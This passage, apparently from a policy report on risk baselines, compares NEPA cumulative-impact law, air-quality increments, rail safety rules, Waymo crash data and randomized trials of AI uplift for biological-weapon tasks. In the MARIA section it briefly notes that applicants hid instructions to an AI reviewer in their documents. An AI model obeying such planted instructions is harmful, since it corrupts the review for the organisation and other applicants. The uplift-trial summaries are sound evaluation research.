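The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) determines only how closely a federal agency must study a project before deciding whether to approve it, whereas nuclear licensing and device clearance determine whether a project or product may go ahead. NEPA allows an agency to approve a project that does great damage, provided the agency has described the damage first. The amount of study depends on whether the project's effects are "significant", and courts have had to decide whether that refers to the harm the project adds or to the total harm once the project is in place.

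### Why "significant" invites small steps

An agency must write an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. These statements can be thousands of pages long. If the agency isn't sure it needs one, it first writes a shorter environmental assessment. If the assessment finds no significant effect, the agency can skip the full statement.

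This gives agencies and developers a reason to divide projects. If the threshold for significance were a hypothetical 100 acres of destroyed wetland, a developer could split a road that would destroy 160 acres into four projects that would destroy 40 acres each, none of which would meet the threshold. An agency can also make a project's effects look small by comparing them with a setting that earlier projects have damaged.

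The federal regulations of 1978 prohibited agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts. Prohibiting them from comparing a project with an already damaged environment is harder, because an agency has to describe the existing environment to work out what the project would change.

### The jail in lower Manhattan

The Second Circuit's *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York, dealt with this problem before those regulations existed. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, was building a jail for about 449 people near apartment blocks in lower Manhattan. It had concluded that the jail would have no significant effect. The court said that agencies should normally consider at least two factors:

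- how far the project's harmful effects exceed those of existing uses in the area
- the absolute harmful effects of the project, including the cumulative harm from adding to conditions that are already bad

The first factor is marginal and corresponds to R − B in the earlier formulas. The court reasoned that one more highway usually does less harm in an area full of roads than in a roadless park. The second factor includes the total, R, because even a slight increase can be significant where conditions are already poor. The judges wrote that one more factory in a polluted industrial area might be the straw that breaks the camel's back.

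Applying these factors, the court saw little problem with an office building planned beside the new jail. The building resembled its surroundings, and most of its staff would only be moving from the nearby courthouse. The court found the jail harder to judge. Residents disliked living close to a jail, but their apartments were already within two or three blocks of another one, which held about 1,200 prisoners. The court counted this against them, so the existing jail made the new one easier to justify. The court still sent the case back because the agency had made no finding on whether the new jail would increase crime and had not let residents submit evidence.

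The court gave no numbers and did not explain what an agency should do when the two factors conflict. In dissent, Chief Judge Friendly pointed out that "significant" can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous". He wanted a threshold near the low end, so that agencies would write full statements in doubtful cases. Even when agencies are required to consider total harm, they still have to decide how much harm is significant.

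### Aircraft noise over Zion National Park

Thirty years later, the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), where the figures were better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved a replacement airport for St. George, Utah, about 25 miles from Zion National Park. The FAA compared the noise from the new airport with the noise the old one would make if it stayed open, and concluded that the difference was negligible.

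The old airport was expected to get busier anyway, and the FAA included that growth in its baseline. The figures below, some of them calculated from the FAA's, are for flights on established routes over or near the park.

| What the comparison counts | Flights per day in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Increase over the old airport's expected traffic in 2008 | 6 |
| Increase over the old airport's traffic at the time of the study | 23 |
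| All flights using the new airport | 54 |
| All flights over or near the park, if other airports' traffic stayed at 250 | 304 |

The FAA relied on the first figure, which is about 2% of the last. The court said that this might be "a splendid incremental analysis" but that it left out the essential part. Nobody could tell whether another 2% would be significant without knowing how much noise the park already had. The FAA replied that the old airport was a proper benchmark and that flights from other airports had nothing to do with St. George. The court rejected both arguments as reasons to ignore the total. It told the FAA to consider air tours, flights from every airport and the National Park Service's sound measurements. The court found only that the FAA lacked the information to rule out significant noise.

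The environmental group that sued wanted the FAA to compare aircraft noise with the park's natural quiet. The FAA objected that natural quiet excludes all human sound and so does not represent existing conditions. That is true, but a baseline of existing conditions includes all the noise people have already added.

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks from the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. Stocks have fallen further by the time the next generation starts, and it treats the lower level as normal. This produces a rolling baseline even if nobody chooses one. Pauly suggested using old anecdotes and historical accounts to reconstruct what the sea used to contain. An AI evaluator who started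 work in 2026 could make the same mistake by treating that year's chatbots as the natural background.

### The definition of cumulative impact and its removal

The D.C. Circuit relied on a 1978 definition from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises on NEPA. The Council defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carried them out. Such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time.

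Agencies had to include other people's actions, so they could not consider only their own share of the effects. Including past actions also gave some protection against a shifting baseline, although in 2005 the Council advised agencies that they could usually use present conditions to represent the combined effect of past actions. This spared them from researching the history of every old road and mine, but it also made long declines easier to miss.

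The definition changed repeatedly after 2020:

- In 2020 the Council repealed it and limited the effects that agencies had to consider to those with a reasonably close causal link to the project. Agencies were to describe foreseeable trends and other planned projects as part of the existing environment, which moved them from the harm under assessment into the baseline.
- In 2022 the Council restored cumulative effects.
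- In 2024 it kept them and brought back an older approach to significance, based on a project's setting and the intensity of its effects.
- In February 2025 it issued an interim rule removing all of its NEPA regulations, with effect from April 11.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026. President Carter had ordered the Council in 1977 to issue binding regulations, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council removed the regulations because it concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies without the order.

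### What *Seven County* left in place

In May 2025, between the interim rule and the final one, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railway lines, had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages. In it, the Board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. An appeals court found the analysis inadequate.

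The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee that its own project will lead to them. It said that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to include, and that a flaw in the statement does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval. An agency may still have to consider the more distant effects of its own project, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. The Court also recognized that some projects are closely interrelated, such as a ski resort and housing built next to it at the same time.

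Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal power to reject a railway because of what customers would do with its cargo. Her opinion includes the Board's estimate that the extra oil could cause between 0.04% and 0.1% of global greenhouse-gas emissions. The upper figure is a small percentage, but it is about the share that Sweden or Ireland emits.

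WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the Court did not specifically address cumulative effects. The challengers in *Seven County* wanted the Board to study new harm that other companies would do because of the railway, whereas the Zion court wanted the FAA to count existing noise when judging how much the airport's own noise mattered. A judge could therefore follow *Seven County* and still require the Zion analysis.

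Commentators disagree about how much room the decision leaves for cumulative analysis. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that it erodes such analysis by shifting the main question from what an agency can foresee to what it has power over. According to Duquesne Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered*, the decision narrows the analysis of cumulative effects but does not eliminate it.

Early rulings mostly favour agencies. Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, did not require the Forest Service to assess a separate housing development together with a mine. The American College of Environmental Lawyers quotes the statement in a D.C. Circuit opinion that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted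 13 later cases from 2025, of which agencies won about 92%. That sample is small and covers every kind of NEPA dispute, so it is weak evidence about cumulative effects.

As of 2026, no regulation requires all federal agencies to analyse cumulative impacts. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) still requires them to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of a proposed action, and the Council on Environmental Quality's guidance of February 2025 says that this applies whether or not those effects are labelled cumulative. Whether an agency must do more depends largely on its own procedures. The Department of the Interior dropped its requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

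Challengers can still cite *Hanly*, because the Second Circuit based its two factors on the word "significantly", which remains in the statute. The D.C. Circuit likewise remarked that, even without the regulations, it would be hard to see how an agency could judge significance without evaluating existing noise. These arguments are reasonable, but challengers now have to overcome much stronger deference to the agency.

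### California and small shares of a large problem

California courts, applying the state's own California Environmental Quality Act, have looked more closely at the argument that a small share doesn't matter. In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), a city had approved a coal-fired power plant in an area with a serious ozone problem. The city's environmental report called the plant's contribution insignificant because the plant would produce less than 1% of the area's emissions.

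The California Court of Appeal rejected this comparison. Under the city's method, the worse the existing pollution, the less any new source would matter. A plant that emits 10 tons a day accounts for a tenth of the pollution in an area that emits 100 tons, but only a hundredth in an area that emits 1,000. The court said the city should have asked whether any additional emissions were significant, given how serious the problem already was.

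Taken literally, that might make every addition significant. A different panel addressed this problem in *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002). State guidelines had let agencies disregard a project's contribution if conditions would be essentially the same with or without it. The court struck down this blanket exemption because each of a long series of projects could qualify. But it also said that the law contains no "one additional molecule" rule, under which any increase would be significant. It reasoned that the threshold for significance should be lower where the existing problem is greater.

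Under the court's approach, the permitted increase d gets smaller as the baseline B rises. This is the opposite of a percentage rule, though still more lenient than an absolute limit. However, the court gave no formula, and an allowance that shrinks but never reaches zero can still let the total rise. In practice, many local air districts treat a project's emissions as significant if they exceed a fixed number of tons per year.

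A finding of significance has more consequences in California than under NEPA. The agency must adopt feasible measures to reduce the harm and explain why the project's benefits justify any significant harm that remains.

### Clean Air Act increments

The federal Clean Air Act does limit the total. Since 1977, in areas that meet the national air-quality standards, it has limited how far pollution may rise above a baseline tied to a date. The permitted rise, called an increment, applies to all new sources together. The national standard is a ceiling on top of that, and whichever limit is lower applies:

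R ≤ the lower of B₀ + D and L

B₀ is the concentration on the baseline date, D is the increment for all new sources combined, and L is the national standard. For nitrogen dioxide, the increment in most areas is 25 micrograms per cubic metre as a yearly average, and the standard is about 100. The table shows the effect in three invented areas.

| Baseline | Baseline plus increment | National standard | Highest permitted total | Room for growth |
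|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 100 | 45 | 25 |
| 60 | 85 | 100 | 85 | 25 |
| 90 | 115 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With only a ceiling, pollution in the first area could rise fivefold, and with only an increment, pollution in the third area could exceed the standard. Large national parks and wilderness areas have a much smaller increment of 2.5.

Suppose three factories apply to build in the second area. The first would add 12 micrograms and the second 9, leaving 4 of the 25 allowed. The third would add only 6, but it fails because the combined increase would be 27. It could still go ahead if an existing plant cut its contribution by 2. Dividing the third factory into two smaller ones would not help, because both would draw on the same allowance. The nuclear rule, by contrast, gives each change its own allowance.

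An area's baseline date is usually the date of the first complete permit application for a large new source there, after a starting date fixed by law. Baseline dates therefore differ between areas, but an area's baseline doesn't rise each time a new factory opens. The rule has weaknesses, because it accepts most of the pollution that existed on the baseline date and usually gives the allowance to whoever applies first.

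Very small contributions can also avoid full assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long let a source skip the full calculation if its predicted effect is below a set level (1 microgram for the yearly average of nitrogen dioxide). Thirty sources each adding 0.9 micrograms would together add 27, more than the whole increment. In 2013 a federal appeals court threw out an exemption of this kind for fine particles, after the EPA conceded that it had drafted the rule too broadly.

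A similar rule for AI would limit how much risk all developers together could add to the level on a chosen date, such as the end of 2023. It would be harder to apply than the air-quality rule because AI evaluators cannot model how much each developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe and check the result with instruments, as air-quality engineers can for the pollution from each chimney.

### How well agencies do cumulative analysis

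Reviews of actual assessments are mostly old and mostly critical. Burris and Canter examined 30 US assessments in *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (1997), whose title states their conclusion. Cooper and Sheate (2002), in *Cumulative effects assessment*, reviewed 50 UK environmental statements and found that only about half mentioned cumulative effects. Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, suggested that the usual practice might be doing more harm than good, because it gave the impression that someone was managing cumulative effects. They recommended that governments study these effects across whole regions instead of leaving each developer to study them for one project.

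These reviews cover only the contents of the documents and don't measure what happened to the environment afterwards. But they suggest that a legal duty to consider cumulative effects won't achieve much if whoever must carry it out has little data on other people's projects and wants approval for their own.

Critics object that such analysis costs a great deal and changes few decisions. The majority in *Seven County* complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write longer and longer statements, and that opponents had used NEPA to delay even wind and solar farms. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014), the median statement at the Department of Energy cost $1.4 million in contractors' fees. The St. George case supports the claim that analysis changes few decisions. After losing in court, the FAA prepared a full impact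 statement, and the new airport still opened in 2011.

The cost figures cover whole statements, though, and nobody seems to have isolated the cost of the cumulative-effects analysis. Counting final approvals also misses changes that agencies make earlier. An agency can avoid a full statement by changing a project until its effects are no longer significant, for example by moving a road away from a wetland, and the final decision then looks like a routine approval. The Government Accountability Office found too little data to compare the costs of NEPA with its benefits.

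## Rail and automated driving: at least as safe as what is replaced

A new railway or driverless taxi usually takes over journeys that people already make another way. Regulators can therefore require the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. In the earlier notation, this is R − B ≤ 0, a marginal criterion that permits no increase in risk. Medical device clearance works similarly, but in rail and automated driving a rolling baseline can make the rule stricter over time.

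### GAMAB and minimum endogenous mortality

French rail engineers call the principle GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". Under EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, a supplier who uses GAMAB must show that a new system's overall risk is no higher than that of an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that the comparison is of total risk, so one hazard can get worse if others improve enough to offset it. If an old metro line causes 6 deaths a decade from collisions and 4 from falls off platforms, a new line with 2 deaths from collisions and 7 from falls would pass because the total drops from 10 to 9, even though passengers on the platforms would be worse off.

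The same standard offers an absolute test called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the safest age group in developed countries, children between 5 and 15, which it puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. It then assumes that a person is exposed to as many as 20 technical systems and gives each an equal share:

Limit per system = (2 in 10,000) ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 deaths per person per year

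For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, that is 2 in 100 million per hour. The limit is lower for systems where one accident could kill very many people. The table applies both tests to three invented railway lines.

| Yearly risk to a regular passenger, per 100,000 | Old line | New line | GAMAB | Minimum endogenous mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 0.5 | 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
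| Line B | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fail | Pass |
| Line C | 3 | 2 | Pass | Fail |

Dividing by 20 is a rough solution, because if people were exposed to 40 systems that each used its full share, the total risk would be twice the intended amount.

European regulators have combined absolute limits with comparisons to existing safety. When the European Commission (2015) added numerical limits for failures of technical systems, it checked that they would at least maintain the current level of railway safety. Under these limits, a supplier need not further reduce the risk of a failure that could cause a catastrophic accident once it shows that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. In a separate decision, the Commission based its first safety targets on the existing performance of member states' railways so that safety would not get worse in any of them, though such targets can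 let a country with a poor safety record stay at that level.

### When a rolling baseline tightens

If each new line must be at least as safe as the latest one, the permitted risk can never rise:

Rₙ ≤ Rₙ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ R₀

Suppose the first line causes 10 deaths per 10 billion passenger-kilometres, and better signalling and brakes cut that rate by 20% with each new line. The next three lines then have rates of 8, 6.4 and 5.1. A fifth line with a rate of 7 would be acceptable when compared with the first line, but not when compared with the fourth. If the first line remained the baseline, suppliers could build lines with a rate of 10 indefinitely.

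In this example, GAMAB prevents suppliers from giving up improvements that others have already made, but it does not cause those improvements. If progress stopped at the fourth line, the limit would stay at 5.1. The rule is ineffective if a supplier may choose an outdated system for the comparison, as makers of medical devices can.

GAMAB permits no increase in risk, unlike the rules that let AI risk rise, and it applies when a new line replaces an old one rather than running alongside it. But it limits the risk per journey, so the number of deaths can still rise if safer trains attract three times as many passengers.

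### Which human driver?

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim compares one vehicle with one driver, while the second covers the whole road system and therefore includes any extra traffic that automated vehicles create.

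An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain. It did not specify how good the human driver in the comparison should be.

The choice of which driver to compare against can decide the result. Suppose that, per million miles, the average driver has 4 crashes, the average sober driver 3 and a careful and competent driver 2. An automated car with 2.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver and the average sober driver but would not meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

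Researchers mostly compare automated cars with the average driver because police records make that driver's crash rate easy to calculate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, point out that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a crash rate below it does not by itself make a vehicle safe. They consider both the average driver and the careful driver legitimate baselines. The average shows what happens when automated cars replace the present mix of drivers, and the careful driver shows how well a person could do.

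### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the most thoroughly studied record. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The paper reports significantly lower rates than for human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. None of the eleven crash types examined was significantly more common than for human drivers.

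Kusano and his co-authors used Waymo's own mileage and methods the company also uses to publicise its safety. Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. Their preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

| Study | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
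|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Between vehicles at intersections, with injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | Between vehicles at intersections, with airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | All crashes a person would probably report to the police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% | 63% to 98% |

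The main difficulty is that companies must report far smaller incidents than human drivers do. One company report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report about a third of crashes that injure someone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. These judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a yes made Waymo look worse, if anything.

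On these figures, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo would therefore also outperform careful drivers if their crash rate is more than about a third of the human average. The study has no separate crash rate for careful drivers, so whether Waymo meets the British standard remains open.

Even the average driver's crash rate depends on how researchers calculate it. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and his co-authors gives a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, based on unadjusted police reports from the wider urban area. Waymo's website gives 6.71, which includes an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo's cars drive most. The rate for Waymo's cars is also higher on its website, at 0.67 against 0.31 in the study, because the company counts crashes that the IIHS researchers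 left out. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than human drivers on both calculations, by 90% on Waymo's and 76% on the study's, but a car with a smaller advantage might pass one comparison and fail the other.

The time of day matters too. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) contrasts a Tuesday morning commute with driving past bars at 2 a.m. on a weekend. The IIHS study could not adjust for time of day, although 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

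Injuries were lower partly because nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. This benefits the public but is not evidence of better driving.

As under GAMAB, the total can fall while one group is no safer. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this figure comes from only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Kusano et al. found a significant reduction in crashes that injured cyclists, which makes a hidden increase less likely.

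The results for Waymo do not carry over to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company's cars crash less often overall.

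### What the mileage cannot show about deaths

Neither study can show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. In the places and years the IIHS study covers, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none.

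A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate. Showing that it is at least five times safer would take about 680 million miles. A single fatal crash would raise both figures.

By June 2026, Waymo had reported 271.3 million driverless miles. At the same human rate, drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 instead of 58. This measure combines deaths with serious injuries, and the two may not fall by the same proportion. It also compares crashes on surface streets, so it provides little evidence about crashes at freeway speeds.

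Past mileage is also weaker evidence when the software changes. Even after hundreds of millions of safe miles, a faulty update could affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently.

### The case for releasing slightly safer cars

Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for automated cars to be nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. They modelled US road deaths over several decades under different assumptions about how fast the technology would spread and improve. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, earlier release saved more lives under all the conditions they modelled, in many cases over half a million more.

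As a simplified example, suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year and automated cars do a tenth of the driving. A country that released cars 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 400 deaths a year, or 4,000 over ten years. A country that waited those ten years for cars that were 90% safer would then prevent 3,600 deaths a year. If the first country's cars had not improved, the second country would catch up in about fifteen months. Early release therefore saves more lives in the long run only if the cars on the road keep improving, and its advantage is greatest if driving on real roads makes them improve faster. RAND's model assumes continued improvement, which is plausible for software that companies can update.

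Extra traffic could cancel a small safety gain. If cars that crashed 10% less per mile led to 15% more driving, crashes would rise by 3.5%. At Waymo's crash rate, the same journeys would have to involve more than three times as many miles before crashes increased. Teoh and his co-authors mention this risk, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars.

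Early crashes can also delay the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. According to Teoh and colleagues, these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end both programmes. A policy that saves lives in a model may save fewer in practice if it leads to more such crashes and regulators or customers react to them.

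Regulators would also struggle to apply RAND's 10% threshold to deaths. At the human rate above, demonstrating an improvement that small would take more than ten billion miles of driving. Regulators would have to rely on less serious crashes and on simulations, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

### How much safety people ask for

Surveys suggest that many people would reject a self-driving car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. They asked some about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerated equally. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than in present traffic.

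According to the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury crash rate was about a fifth of the human rate, which is roughly the level people said they would tolerate but far short of a hundredfold improvement.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, attribute much of the demand to two biases. People trust algorithms less than they trust humans, and most consider themselves better drivers than average. Someone who wrongly believes this may turn down a car that would make them safer. But a sober and careful driver could be worse off in a car 10% safer than the average driver, so the demand is not entirely a mistake. The demand also concerns the risk people would accept for themselves, whereas RAND counted deaths across the whole population.

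Streetsblog, which campaigns for alternatives to driving, objects to using human drivers as the baseline. It cites the transport researcher Todd Litman, who reports that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A car five times safer than a human driver would still be twice as dangerous as a bus or train. This comparison is useful to a city choosing between robotaxis and buses, but less useful for journeys that no bus route covers.

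### MARIA: comparison without known outcomes

Researchers can count the crashes that automated driving causes, but many organisations that replace staff with AI have no record of which past decisions were right. A court, for instance, cannot know what a defendant it detained would have done on bail, and a buyer may learn only years later that a supplier was fraudulent. Chen and colleagues designed their *MARIA* framework for cases like these, including those where an organisation could collect the correct answers but doesn't want to.

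The framework replaces the missing answers with three kinds of comparison. Predictability is how consistently a system gives the same result when evaluators repeat or reword a question. Capability covers benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers and speed. Interaction dominance is measured through games between the two systems, such as one in which each tries to persuade the other. One system is better overall only if it is no worse on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, evaluators call the two incomparable and say what further tests could settle which is better.

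Chen and her co-authors tried part of the framework on an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ too much. They tested what would happen if an AI system replaced one of the first two reviewers. The AI's scores were stable when it assessed each application ten times, but it agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with one another. Its scores may have slightly favoured large suppliers. It worked faster but created new security problems, such as applicants hiding instructions to the AI in their documents. The paper gives no figures for these results, so readers can't judge how large the differences were.

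With mixed results like these, the rule would probably class the two processes as incomparable. The measures can also be misleading. A reviewer who always favours large suppliers is perfectly consistent, and an AI that corrected the previous reviewers' mistakes would agree with them less.

The framework also assumes that the existing process carries a tolerable risk, and that the AI adds no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. Chen and her co-authors acknowledge that organisations often accept old processes only because nothing has gone badly wrong or no better option exists. If the old process is unacceptable, an AI system could match it on every measure and still be unacceptable.

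## Experiments that measure how much a model helps

Researchers measure uplift (p₁ − p₀ in the earlier formula for marginal risk) in randomized trials. Most published trials concern biological weapons.

### How an uplift trial works

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices.
2. They assign these people to two groups at random, so that differences in talent and motivation even out on average.
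3. The control group gets the baseline tools, typically internet search. The other group gets the same tools and the model.
4. Everyone attempts the same safe stand-in for a harmful task, and assessors who don't know who had the model score the results.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's success rate from the other group's.

If 10 of 100 controls succeed and 16 of 100 people with the model do, the estimated uplift is 6 percentage points.

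In the early trials, most participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In a 2024 study, RAND gave some of its 15 teams models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in viability between their plans and those of the other teams. The p-value was 0.64, which means that a difference at least that large would appear 64% of the time if the models had no effect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

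Anthropic's 2025 trial had only eight to ten people per group. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, but no significance test. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), this kind of result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stronger protections. The rise from RAND's result to Anthropic's may reflect better models, but the tasks and scoring also differed.

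### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Of the participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

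| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical single task, estimated by a statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as the main outcome. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant across all participants. The difference on the cell-growing task was close to significant (p = 0.059), and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025).

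After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model because few people had finished the harder ones. They estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. Novices with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though the evidence comes mainly from analyses other than the main outcome.

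One explanation for the small effect is that text cannot teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, even on a step that people could do entirely on a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift, though novices may still be unable to carry out better advice.

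### Two other trials from 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that require only a computer. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without models to more than 17% with them. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so people more skilled at using AI might gain more. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the paper's claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The review suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

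The trial by Gupta and colleagues, many of whom work at Amazon, is the largest. Its 527 non-expert participants wrote attack plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model. Some participants used the model to write a plan from scratch, while others first wrote one without it and then used it to improve the plan.

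The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the increase in a score was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for improved ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added protections in that area, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the researchers tested it again.

### Statistical and practical significance

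A trial that finds no significant difference may not have ruled out a large effect. In the laboratory trial, the control group had five completions, so the other group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result on the test used. If the model had doubled the number of completions to ten, the trial would still have found no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues had planned for higher success rates. They assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with models would complete the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of controls succeeded, so the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about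 350 people per group.

Conversely, a very large trial can find a statistically significant effect that may be too small to affect a release decision, such as a rise from 6.6% to 7.6% with 10,000 people per group. Gupta and colleagues avoid counting such a result as material uplift by requiring a minimum of 10%. But failing to meet their rule doesn't show that a model adds less than 10%, because a noisy trial can miss a larger effect.

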